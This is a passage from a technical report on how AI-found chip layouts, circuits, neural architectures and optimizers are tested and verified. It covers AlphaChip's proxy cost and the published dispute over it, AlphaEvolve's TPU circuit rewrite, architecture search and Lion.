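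The score is a proxy, a quick estimate of how good the finished block would be. With the current default settings of Google's code, one round of training uses 256 layouts, so 400 rounds use about 100,000. If the full design software took three hours per layout, running it on all of them one at a time would take 35 years.

The proxy adds up three costs, and lower is better:

cost = *W* + γ*D* + λ*C*

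In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) worked out the details partly by reverse-engineering a program Google had released without its source code. *W* estimates wirelength. For each set of pins a wire has to join, the program finds the smallest rectangle containing them all and adds its width to its height. Pins at (1, 2), (4, 6) and (6, 3) need a rectangle 5 wide and 4 high, so their estimate is 9. *W* is the average of these estimates, divided by the width plus the height of the whole block. *D* is the average density of the fullest 10% of grid cells. *C* is the average of the worst 5% of congestion values, which are based on a rough estimate of each wire's route.

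The weights γ and λ determine how much density and congestion count. Cheng and colleagues found three versions: 0.01 for both in the *Nature* paper, 1 for density and 0.5 for congestion in Google's code, and 0.5 for both in advice from Google engineers. The choice can change which layout looks better. The same team later published *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025), which includes layouts of a four-core processor called BlackParrot by AlphaChip and by a human expert:

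| Both weights | AlphaChip | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.755 + 0.5 × 1.053 = 0.970 | 0.054 + 0.5 × 1.158 + 0.5 × 1.260 = 1.263 |
| 0.01 | 0.066 + 0.01 × 0.755 + 0.01 × 1.053 = 0.084 | 0.054 + 0.01 × 1.158 + 0.01 × 1.260 = 0.078 |

AlphaChip does better in the first row, and the human expert does better in the second. The second comparison is unfair to AlphaChip because it was trained with weights of 0.5. The *Nature* version may also have scaled the costs differently.

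The proxy doesn't measure whether signals arrive on time, whatever weights it uses. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists power delivery, electrical characteristics and the empty margin around each macro as other factors that affect a layout's quality. AlphaChip leaves all of these to later steps.

### From a placed block to sign-off

Engineers next give the macro positions to commercial design software. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, the software shifts the macros onto legal positions, adds a power grid and places every standard cell from scratch. It then builds the network for the clock signal, routes the wires and makes final adjustments. It reports the block's area, power use, wire length and timing, and counts violations of the factory's design rules, such as wires that run too close together.

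The timing report is based on slack, the time left in the clock cycle when a signal arrives. BlackParrot's target clock ticks every 1,300 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), so a signal that needs 1,397 picoseconds has a slack of −97 picoseconds. *BBOPlace-Bench* (2025) defines worst negative slack as the largest shortfall on any path and total negative slack as the sum over all failing paths.

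Cheng and colleagues compared AlphaChip with several other methods. Simulated annealing makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting those that make it worse. RePlAce, an academic program, treats components like electric charges that repel one another. The commercial tool comes from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. For BlackParrot in an older, 45-nanometre manufacturing process, the finished layouts compare as follows:

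| Method | Proxy cost | Wire (metres) | Worst shortfall (picoseconds) | Total shortfall (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 230 | 3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 230 | 1,487 |
| Commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 | 144 | 356 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 191 | 868 |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 97 | 322 |

The human layout has the worst proxy cost and the best timing, while simulated annealing has the best proxy cost and the largest total timing shortfall. None of the five layouts meets the timing target. Engineers would have to repair the slow paths or lower the clock speed from 769 megahertz to about 716 for the human layout and 654 for AlphaChip's.

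The proxy predicted timing poorly on Ariane as well as on BlackParrot. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, its rank correlation was 0.40 with wire length, 0.05 with the worst timing shortfall and 0.09 with the total timing shortfall. A correlation of 0.40 means that the proxy puts about 70% of pairs of layouts in the right order for wire length. For total shortfall, it gets about 55% right, little better than chance.

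Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) object in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an earlier version of this analysis looked only at layouts with low proxy costs, which left out most of the team's own results. The newer version has a similar cutoff. The objection is fair if the question is whether the proxy can steer training away from terrible layouts, which it probably can. But engineers choosing among good layouts need to know how well the proxy ranks them.

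Sign-off is the final set of checks before tape-out. A specialised timing tool analyses every path at the extremes of temperature and voltage that the chip should tolerate. It checks for signals that arrive too late or too early, and slowing the clock doesn't fix the early ones. Other tools check the finished drawing against the factory's rules, confirm that the drawn wires match the intended connections, and look for places where the supply voltage drops too far.

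The sign-off tool sometimes finds a late signal on a path that the layout software had passed. Engineers then repair the path and repeat the checks. They can avoid some of these repeats by setting the layout software to require a larger timing margin, but the chip then needs more area and power.

These checks apply to every layout, whether a person or software produced it. In the 2023 tests by Cheng and colleagues, layouts of MemPool, a large design, had about 5,000 design-rule violations with AlphaChip's code, 31,000 with a placer from Nvidia and 45,000 with simulated annealing. The human and commercial layouts had none. No factory would accept thousands of violations, so engineers would have had to fix or discard those layouts. In the later tests, all the MemPool layouts in the same manufacturing process were free of violations.

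AlphaChip therefore automates one step in a long process. People still set the size of the block and the positions of its outside connections, run the later steps, repair what fails, and decide whether to keep the layout. Goldie and colleagues write that winning the TPU team's trust took a long time, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the team's metrics.

### Layouts in Google's chips

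Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took less than six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics, including power, performance and area. *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) points out that the main results cover only five TPU blocks, and that the paper doesn't describe the human designers' experience or effort. The six hours also exclude 48 hours of pre-training on 20 other blocks.

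The comparison also came before sign-off. The *Nature* paper reports measurements taken when the design software had planned the wire routes only in outline, whereas Cheng and colleagues waited until it had finished routing. Problems that appeared later could have affected the human and AlphaChip layouts differently. Goldie and colleagues explain that they treat area as a fixed limit and don't try to reduce it, so they would expect AlphaChip's area to be no better than the human layout's.

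The reply by Goldie and colleagues also lists the AlphaChip layouts that went into three generations of TPU:

| Chip | Tape-out | AlphaChip layouts |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 |

In March 2024, Google also adopted seven layouts for Axion, a general-purpose data center processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* charts the average reduction in wirelength compared with the TPU design team's layouts. According to Goldie and colleagues, the share of blocks and the margin over human experts both grew with each generation.

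These accounts don't give the total number of blocks in each chip, so 25 could be most of Trillium's blocks or a small fraction. They also omit timing and power results for the blocks, and the number of AlphaChip layouts the TPU team rejected.

Leaving rejected layouts out of the average can make AlphaChip look better than the human team even if it isn't. Suppose the two are equally good overall, and the difference in wirelength between their layouts varies randomly from block to block with a standard deviation of 5%. If engineers use AlphaChip's layout only where its wirelength is shorter, the layouts they adopt from it will have about 4% less wirelength on average than the human team's layouts for the same blocks. The chip benefits because engineers can choose the better of two layouts for each block, but the average wouldn't show which method is better. It is unclear whether Google's average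 covers only adopted layouts.

The evidence that the layouts were safe to manufacture is much better. Google has built these TPUs, runs its own AI models on them and rents them to customers. A serious timing or wiring fault in one of the blocks would probably have shown up in sign-off, in tests of the first chips, or in years of heavy use. Google hasn't published sign-off reports for the blocks, so outsiders can't tell how much repair the layouts needed, but it had strong commercial reasons to run the normal checks. Working chips don't show that another method would have produced worse ones.

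### The dispute over AlphaChip's gains

Cheng and colleagues tested Google's released AlphaChip code in 2023 on three processor designs, each in two manufacturing processes. Simulated annealing got a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five. AlphaChip had a smaller total timing shortfall in four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs. Annealing also had a lower proxy cost on each of 17 older public test circuits.

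Markov drew on this study and on an unpublished one from inside Google to argue that AlphaChip lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He said the annealing baseline in the *Nature* paper was weak because it lacked useful moves, such as shifting a macro directly to a new place. He also argued that the paper misused RePlAce by running it on clusters when it was designed for individual cells.

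Markov suggests "dogfooding", a company's use of its own products, as a reason Google would use an inferior method. Some blocks don't affect a chip's speed, so Google could have tried AlphaChip there at little risk. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, since the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project and matters far more to Google than a research paper does. Their argument makes it unlikely that Google knowingly accepted worse chips, but the TPU team may still have used AlphaChip mainly on blocks where any decent layout would do.

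Goldie and colleagues' main reply was that the 2023 study had not run their method properly. The study used no pre-training, which they compare to testing the Go-playing program AlphaGo without first training it on any games. It used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16. They also said that training stopped too early on at least four of the six cases, and that the designs used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google works at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

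Google also ran a blind test in May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the engineer responsible ranked unlabelled layouts by their final metrics, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often, followed by human experts and then commercial tools. It beat one commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 15 to 1 less than 0.1% of the time. But Google tested only its own blocks and hasn't published the measurements, partly because software licences forbid public comparisons with the commercial tools.

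Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Kahng, the senior author of the 2023 study, had also helped develop RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues, who were defending their own paper, write that Markov had worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools, and had not disclosed that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study.

Cheng and colleagues answered most of the technical objections in the updated study, which a journal accepted in December 2025 after two rounds of review:

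| Objection | 2023 study | Updated study |
|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | Trained from scratch | Also used Google's model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Too little computing | 26 collecting processes, 8 GPUs | 256 collecting processes, 8 GPUs |
| Training too short | Usually 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, with repeats after failures |
| Old processes | 45 and 12 nanometres | Added two sets of 7-nanometre tests |

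The team still used eight GPUs, but Google engineers had recommended that setup in a follow-up paper. On Google's Ariane test case, the team's AlphaChip runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, better than Google's published 0.787. This is good evidence that the team ran the software correctly.

The main results changed little. Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine combinations of design and process. It produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven, but AlphaChip had the smaller total timing shortfall in six, by the paper's count. Human experts did better than AlphaChip in five of the six cases with larger designs. For BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, AlphaChip used about 24 times as much computing as annealing, counting each GPU as ten processors.

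Pre-training made less difference on Ariane than Goldie and colleagues had suggested. They reported that an untrained network needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. In the updated study, both took about the same time to find a good layout in each of three processes. But on a design with 532 macros, made from four copies of Google's Ariane, training from scratch failed in every attempt, while the pre-trained model succeeded.

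Even on Google's own 7-nanometre data, annealing's layout had 12% less estimated wire than the AI's and took 10 hours instead of 189. The commercial tool's layout had 22% less and took about five minutes. The age of the manufacturing process therefore can't explain the result. But the data lacked the information needed to measure timing.

The updated study also weakened one of the team's earlier criticisms. AlphaChip's code uses a rough starting layout from commercial software when it groups the standard cells, and the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned this. In 2023, removing the useful starting positions made wires up to 10% longer. Goldie and colleagues replied that skipping the step entirely made no difference on a TPU block, and results were also similar without it in the updated study.

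In nine runs of AlphaChip from scratch on one version of Ariane, the total timing shortfall ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds, while the proxy cost stayed between 0.934 and 0.965. With that much variation, comparing the methods on one run each could easily give the wrong winner on timing. Wire length varied much less, and annealing's wires were 11% shorter on average.

The updated study evaluates the method from 2021, which may differ from what Google uses now. Its main comparison left out DREAMPlace, a newer program that Google recommends for positioning the standard cells. The team also could not test real TPU blocks, which may suit AlphaChip better because it was trained on similar ones.

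*Nature* meanwhile reviewed the paper. In September 2023, it added an editor's note warning that the performance claims were in question. Data Center Dynamics reports that an independent expert retracted a commentary that had praised the work. Markov's article also repeats allegations of misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They quote an April 2024 message in which a *Nature* editor wrote that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the authors.

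The addendum gives more detail about the method and reports that AlphaChip has been used in production on blocks with more than 500 macros. Google released the pre-trained model at the same time. Markov objects that the addendum adds results for only one more TPU block, again without giving the block's details. *Nature*'s decision means that its editors saw no need for a correction, but the review didn't include a new comparison with the best available tools.

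Google says a second team inside the company reproduced the *Nature* results before the code was released, and the chipmaker MediaTek says it has extended AlphaChip for its own designs. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by researchers outside Google, though other researchers had reproduced Cheng and colleagues' own annealing results. Google and DeepMind didn't provide any benchmarks showing AlphaChip's performance when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them.

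On public designs, AlphaChip usually does worse than methods that use less computing power, although its layouts sometimes have better timing than those from simulated annealing. On TPU blocks, it may well have beaten both Google's engineers and the commercial tools of 2020, but the evidence comes from Google itself. Google could settle much of this by releasing one older TPU block with its human and AlphaChip layouts, so others could run the same design software on both.

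### AlphaEvolve's rewritten circuit

AlphaEvolve worked at an earlier stage of design. Engineers describe a circuit's behaviour in a language called Verilog, which synthesis software translates into logic gates. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the Verilog for an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit, to reduce area and power without changing what the circuit does. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and TPU designers confirmed that it was correct.

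The synthesis software later found the same saving independently. This supports the designers' conclusion, because such software should remove a bit only if the circuit's behaviour stays the same. The finished chip might therefore have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and say the rewrite demonstrates that AlphaEvolve can contribute early in the design process. They give no figures for the area or power saved.

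### Proving that two circuits match

Chip designers normally check a rewrite like this with logical equivalence checking, which covers every allowed input, as Volta's checks on kernels do. Unlike Volta's checks, the proof can account for rounding, because circuits work with individual bits and any rounding is part of the circuit's logic.

Consider a circuit that squares a whole number from 0 to 3. Let *a* and *b* be the number's two binary digits, so that the number is 2*a* + *b*. An engineer could use an ordinary multiplier and feed the number into both of its inputs. In the table, AND gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and XOR gives 1 when they differ:

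| Output bit | Multiplier | Simplified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Eights | *a* AND (*a* AND *b*) | *a* AND *b* |
| Fours | *a* XOR (*a* AND *b*) | *a* AND (NOT *b*) |
| Twos | (*a* AND *b*) XOR (*b* AND *a*) | 0 |
| Ones | *b* AND *b* | *b* |

The possible squares are 0, 1, 4 and 9, which are 0000, 0001, 0100 and 1001 in binary. The twos bit is always 0, so the circuit doesn't need the gates that calculate it.

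An equivalence checker feeds the same *a* and *b* into both circuits and connects each pair of corresponding outputs to an XOR gate. It then looks for an input that makes any of these gates output 1. No such input exists here, so the circuits are equivalent. Suppose a search had also removed the eights bit, which is 0 for three of the four inputs. The checker would then return *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 as a counterexample, because the original circuit gives 9 and the new one gives 1.

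A checker can easily try every input when there are only four, but a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has far too many to try. Checkers therefore use logical rules to simplify the circuits and rule out differences for whole groups of inputs at once. Multipliers are among the hardest circuits to check, so engineers often mark internal points that should match. Most circuits also store values between clock ticks. The checker usually pairs up the storage elements in the two versions and compares the logic between them, which is much harder if the rewrite has moved or removed some of those elements.

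The result also depends on which inputs the engineer allows. If the rest of the chip never sends 3 to the squaring circuit, the eights bit is unnecessary. The checker will accept its removal only if someone tells it to ignore 3, and the proof then applies only if the circuit never receives 3. Novikov and colleagues don't say whether the bits AlphaEvolve removed were unnecessary for every input or only for those that the TPU uses.

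An equivalence check can't detect a mistake that was already in the original circuit, because an equivalent circuit has the same mistake. Engineers look for such mistakes by simulating the circuit on test cases and by proving that it has particular properties. They can also repeat the equivalence check after synthesis and layout, because the design software replaces gates and adds new ones to strengthen signals during those steps.

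### What Google disclosed about verification

Novikov and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the final version of the circuit had to pass "robust verification methods", but they didn't name the methods. Equivalence checking is the obvious choice for a small rewrite of an existing circuit, and the TPU team very likely used it. The designers may also have simulated the circuit or reasoned through the code by hand. Google planned to include the rewrite in an upcoming TPU, so it would also have to pass sign-off with the rest of the chip.

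In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve was regularly used to design the next generation of TPUs. In the same update, Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist, said that AlphaEvolve had proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google integrated it into the silicon of those chips. Dean doesn't identify the circuit, but it seems to be different from the one in the 2025 paper, because that paper described its rewrite as simple.

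The update does not describe how Google verified this circuit, what the circuit does or how much it saves. An engineer can check the removal of a few bits by reading the code, but reading is less reliable for a counterintuitive design, so a formal proof matters more there. A change that also altered when the circuit stores its values would need a harder kind of equivalence check. Google's normal process probably covers both cases, but the only evidence outsiders have that the circuit passed is the company's decision to put it in a chip.

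## Testing discovered architectures and optimizers, which change what a model computes

A new neural network architecture is meant to give different outputs from the old one, so an equivalence check can't verify it. The old model's weights often don't fit the new structure, so engineers have to train the new network before they can test it.

Fully training every candidate would take too much compute, so the search scores candidates with short training runs or small tasks. The team then retrains the best few at full size, tests them on held-out data, and times them on the device that will run them. The candidates' ranking can easily change from one stage to the next.

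### A search for phone models

*MnasNet* (2018) describes a Google search for image-recognition networks that run quickly on phones. A controller, itself a small neural network, proposes designs by choosing the type, size and number of layers in each part of the network. It can choose among about 10¹³ designs, all variations on MobileNetV2, which people had designed. For each proposal, the search measures accuracy (*ACC*) and latency (*LAT*), the time the phone takes to process one image. It combines them using a target latency, *T*:

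score = *ACC* × (*LAT*/*T*)ʷ

The team set *w* to −0.07. If a design is 75% accurate and takes 96 milliseconds against a target of 80, its score is:

0.75 × (96/80)⁻⁰·⁰⁷ ≈ 0.75 × 0.987 ≈ 0.74

A design that is 74% accurate and exactly on target would get the same score, so the penalty is mild. The team also considered a stricter version, with *w* = −1 for designs over the target, which would give a score of 0.625.

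The value of −0.07 comes from an observation that doubling latency usually raised accuracy by about 5% in relative terms, for example from 70% to 73.5%. For the slower, more accurate design to score the same as the faster one, 1.05 × 2ʷ must equal 1, so *w* = −log₂ 1.05 ≈ −0.07. Because higher accuracy can offset extra latency in the score, the search can return a design that misses the latency target. The main model, MnasNet-A1, took 78 milliseconds against a target of 75.

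The search timed each design on a Pixel 1 phone because counting arithmetic operations gave a poor estimate of speed. Two earlier networks, MobileNet and NASNet, need about the same number of operations, but MobileNet took 113 milliseconds and NASNet took 183.

Accuracy took much longer to measure, so the search trained each design for only five passes through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. It then tested the design on 50,000 images held back from the training data. The search tried about 8,000 designs, and the team fully trained the best 15. The five-pass test could have eliminated a slow-learning design that would have been the most accurate after full training, and no one would have noticed.

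MnasNet-A1 classified 75.2% of ImageNet's separate validation images correctly, compared with 72.0% for MobileNetV2, which was slightly faster. Some of the gain came from a human-designed building block that MobileNetV2 lacked. Without that block, the search still found a design that scored 74.5%. Luck in the choice of test images can't explain the difference, because with 50,000 images, picking the best of 15 equally good designs would inflate the result by only about 0.3 points.

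### From MnasNet to MobileNetV3

The larger model in *Searching for MobileNetV3* (2019) starts from MnasNet-A1. A program called NetAdapt then makes it faster in small steps. At each step, it generates several slightly faster versions, trains each briefly, and keeps the one that loses the least accuracy per millisecond saved. Once the design is fast enough, the team retrains it from scratch.

The old objective didn't suit the smaller model, because accuracy depends more strongly on latency in small networks. The team changed *w* to −0.15, so that an 11% relative gain in accuracy offsets a doubling of latency, and ran a new search. The right exponent depends on the target model size, and someone has to notice when the current exponent no longer suits that size.

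Engineers also changed parts of the network that the search could not. Moving one layer near the end saved 7 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy, and using half as many filters in the first layer saved another 2. The finished large model was as accurate as MnasNet-A1 and 28–29% faster on three generations of phone:

| Phone | MnasNet-A1 (milliseconds) | MobileNetV3-Large (milliseconds) |
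|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 71 | 51 |
| Pixel 2 | 86 | 61 |
| Pixel 3 | 61 | 44 |

The gain therefore wasn't specific to the phone used in the original search. MnasNet-A1 had taken 78 milliseconds on a Pixel 1 in its original paper, so a team comparing two designs should time both again with the same software.

Google later produced a related model, MobileNetEdgeTPU, for the Edge TPU, a small accelerator built into some Pixel phones. Engineers have to time a design again on such a chip, because an operation that is fast on a phone's main processor can be slow on an accelerator.

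There is much less evidence about use in products. The MnasNet and MobileNetV3 papers report benchmark scores and phone timings, which outsiders can repeat. They don't identify a product feature that depends on either model, and they don't report results from users. A phone with an Edge TPU doesn't necessarily use MobileNetEdgeTPU.

### How much credit the search deserves

To check whether a search worked well, researchers can compare the designs it finds with designs picked at random from the same set. A good final model doesn't prove that the search worked well, because the people who chose the possible designs may already have excluded the bad ones, or the training method may have made most of the difference.

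Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, drew designs at random and stopped training the weaker ones early. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, random search had an error rate of 2.85%, compared with a published 2.89% for ENAS, a leading search method. The two methods were also nearly equal on a language task. Another method, DARTS, did better than random search with about the same amount of computing. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers on new search methods from major conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

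In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) compared eight search methods with random designs on five image datasets. For each comparison, they trained eight designs found by the search method and eight random ones in the same way. The random designs were more accurate on average in 13 of the 40 comparisons, and only one method beat random choice on all five datasets.

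On CIFAR-10, training techniques such as longer training and more varied training images raised accuracy by over 3 percentage points, while the best search method gained 0.69 points over random designs. Yang and colleagues also trained 214 random designs from the set that DARTS searches, and every one scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. Retraining 32 designs with a different random seed changed accuracy by an average of only 0.13 points, but it reversed the order of about a quarter of the pairs of designs.

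The designs in these two studies were too similar for any search to gain much, so the results don't show that architecture search is useless in general. Neither study tested MnasNet, where designs also differ in latency. A newer system, *LLMForge* (2026), searches for small language models suited to particular chips. Its directed search did modestly better than random search, scoring 1.05 compared with 0.97 on a measure of the trade-offs each found between competing goals.

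A company that has already tested a finished model may not need to know whether a good search method or luck produced it. The difference matters when the company decides whether to pay for another search, which may cost far more than improving how the model is trained.

### Whether a change works elsewhere

A design can also do well in the setting where the search found it and poorly in others. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained them with nearly identical settings. Most brought no meaningful improvement. One of the designs was the Evolved Transformer, which an automated search had produced by starting from the standard version:

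| Measure | Standard transformer | Evolved Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps per second | 3.50 | 3.09 |
| Final loss (lower is better) | 1.838 | 1.863 |
| Language understanding | 71.66 | 73.67 |
| Answering questions | 23.02 | 24.07 |
| Summarising news | 17.78 | 10.76 |
| English–German translation | 26.62 | 26.58 |

A team that tested only language understanding and question answering might have adopted the Evolved Transformer and ended up with much worse summaries.

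Keeping the settings fixed may have put some designs at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues tried 25 other configurations for one of them, the Universal Transformer, but it still didn't match the standard model. They also asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, ran a similar test of 19 mostly newer changes on models with 1.2 billion parameters. Across three random seeds, the standard model's average score on 12 benchmarks had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. Six changes appeared to help, but some apparent gains are likely to be luck when 19 changes are tested. Only two passed a stricter threshold that accounted for this, and one of them, HybridNorm, repeatedly failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

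The result for the other, Softpick, is less certain than it looks, because three runs give only a rough idea of normal variation. Zhao and colleagues also compared three Softpick runs directly with the three standard ones and got a p-value of 0.0053, but correcting for 19 tests raises it to about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. ReLU², which came from an earlier architecture search, gained about 0.5 points but missed the stricter threshold.

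The study also found that loss can be a poor guide to ability. One change to attention raised the loss on unseen text by only 2.4% compared with the standard model, but lowered the average benchmark score by 16 points. A search that used loss alone would have ranked this design close to the standard one.

### Searched designs in released language models

Training a large language model from scratch for every candidate architecture is impractical, so Nvidia's Puzzle system starts from a trained model. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) applied it to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. In each layer, the system can choose from six options for attention and nine for the other main part, the feed-forward network. The options include using a smaller version of the part or leaving it out. This gives 54 combinations per layer and about 10¹³⁸ possible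 models.

Puzzle first trains the replacement parts separately to imitate the originals. It then puts one replacement at a time into the original model and measures the damage, for example by how much the model's next-token probabilities change. To estimate the damage from a complete design, it adds up these separate measurements:

estimated damage = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₈₀

Here *d*₁ is the damage from the option chosen for layer 1, and so on. A solver looks for the design with the smallest total damage within limits on memory, latency and throughput, using timings from the target chip. It usually finds a good one within seconds.

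The sum can be wrong because the layers affect one another. Suppose either of two layers can retrieve a name from earlier in the text. Removing one does little harm because the other still works, so both get low damage scores. But removing both leaves the model unable to retrieve the name. To repair such problems, Nvidia trains the assembled model to imitate the original. For Nemotron-51B, this took 45 billion tokens, compared with more than 15 trillion for the original model's training.

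The original model serves as a reference, but nobody expects the new model to match it within a fixed tolerance. The average KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities fell from 0.19 to 0.08 during training. Nvidia used benchmarks to judge whether the remaining difference was acceptable. The new model, Nemotron-51B, kept an average of 98.4% of the original's accuracy and had 2.17 times its throughput.

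*Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes two later Puzzle models that Nvidia released for commercial use. The smaller, Super, has 49 billion parameters and runs five times as fast as its 70-billion-parameter parent on a single H100 GPU. But the parent runs best across four GPUs, and Super's advantage over that setup is about 2.17 times.

The larger model, Ultra, cut the number of parameters from 405 billion to 253 billion. Nvidia then trained it on another 153 billion tokens and compared it with its parent:

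| Test | Llama 3.1, 405 billion | Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 88.6 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 69.6 | 80.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| Long texts (RULER) | 73.7 | 83.2 |

Ultra's better math scores probably come from its extra training, which the parent model didn't receive, rather than from the new architecture. To isolate the effect of the architecture, Nvidia would have had to train both models on the same additional data. But the table shows that Ultra's smaller architecture can support these scores, which is what most customers need to know.

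*Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) applies Puzzle to another type of model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. For long texts, the search took eight of the 18 attention layers that could read the whole text and restricted them to a limited window. This cut the model's stored attention data by 40%, but it could also make distant details harder to find, so tests on long documents are essential.

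*Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) focuses on experts, parts of a model that each process only some of the tokens. Puzzle determines how much to cut from each expert layer of Nemotron-3-Super. Nvidia shrank another type of layer by the same amount throughout the model because the software that runs it couldn't handle varying sizes.

Liquid AI used a search to design new models instead of shrinking an existing one. According to its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), the company trained each candidate on a reference dataset and scored it on more than 50 internal evaluations. It also timed every candidate on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor, using the software it planned to release, and rejected any that were too slow or needed too much memory. An earlier Liquid AI search had relied on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and the size of the stored attention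 data, but these measures didn't reliably predict scores on real tasks or performance on a device.

The search repeatedly produced a simple mixture of attention and short convolutions, which combine only nearby tokens. The 1.2-billion-parameter model has ten convolution layers and six attention layers. On a newer Samsung phone, it processed a 1,000-token prompt at 335 tokens per second, faster than Llama-3.2-1B at 229 but slower than Google's Gemma-3-1B at 377.

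Liquid AI's account of the search doesn't give scores for the rejected designs, so outsiders can't tell how close the choice was. They can test the finished models, whose weights are public. But those models were trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, and comparing them with another company's model can't separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the training.

The experiments in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) control for more of these factors. AI agents searched for designs at about 150 million parameters, and the researchers scaled the best one up to 1.3 billion. They gave every design the same total amount of computing, so designs that needed more computing per token trained on fewer tokens. They also held out one type of task, retrieving information from real-world text, for the final evaluation.

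### The Lion optimizer

An optimizer has to work on models that its inventors never tested, including some that don't exist yet. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a better optimizer by randomly editing short programs, starting from the standard optimizer AdamW, and found Lion.

For each weight θ in a model, Lion keeps a running average *m* of past gradients. When a new gradient *g* arrives, it calculates:

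*u* = sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*)

new θ = θ − η(*u* + λθ)

new *m* = 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*

The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ sets how strongly weights are pulled towards zero. If *m* is 0.2 and *g* is −1, then 0.9*m* + 0.1*g* is 0.08, which is positive, so *u* is 1. Apart from the λ term, every weight moves by the same amount however large its gradient is. Lion needs less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average per weight instead of two. One image model needed at least 16 TPU chips with AdamW but only eight with Lion.

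The search scored each program by training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one chip, although the intended tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. During a search, the score on small tasks often kept rising after performance on a task about 500 times larger had begun to fall. This happened early in half of 50 runs. The researchers therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger and then 100 times larger, dropping those that failed to beat the baseline.

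Random search did badly here, with the best of more than 2 million programs still much worse than AdamW. This is probably because nearly all random programs are useless as optimizers, whereas nearly all the designs in the DARTS set work well.

Chen and colleagues then simplified the winning program by hand, removing steps that made no measurable difference to quality. One of the removed steps limited the size of each gradient, and that limit could still matter on rare inputs. Suppose *m* and *g* have both settled at 1, and one bad batch of data gives a gradient of −1,000. The running average *m* drops to about −9, and Lion then moves the weight in the wrong direction for about 220 steps. Training software often limits gradients before they reach the optimizer, which would prevent most of this. A team that switched to Lion would need to check that its software does so.

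Lion's advantage varied widely. It raised one image model's accuracy from 75.48% to 77.44%, but the gain shrank to 0.65 points when the training images were more varied. For language models with up to 7.5 billion parameters, trained on a very large dataset, Lion and the baseline optimizer had the same perplexity throughout. The models trained with Lion did slightly better on language tasks, but Chen and colleagues consider perplexity arguably the more reliable measure. They also expect Lion to have no advantage when each training step uses fewer than 64 examples.

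"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" states in its abstract that the optimizer Lion is "successfully deployed in production systems such as Google's search ads CTR model", which predicts whether people will click on an advertisement. The main text gives no results for this model and doesn't describe how Google tested Lion on it. Google could have compared the model's predictions with actual clicks, but outsiders can't tell whether Lion made the predictions more accurate or just made training cheaper.

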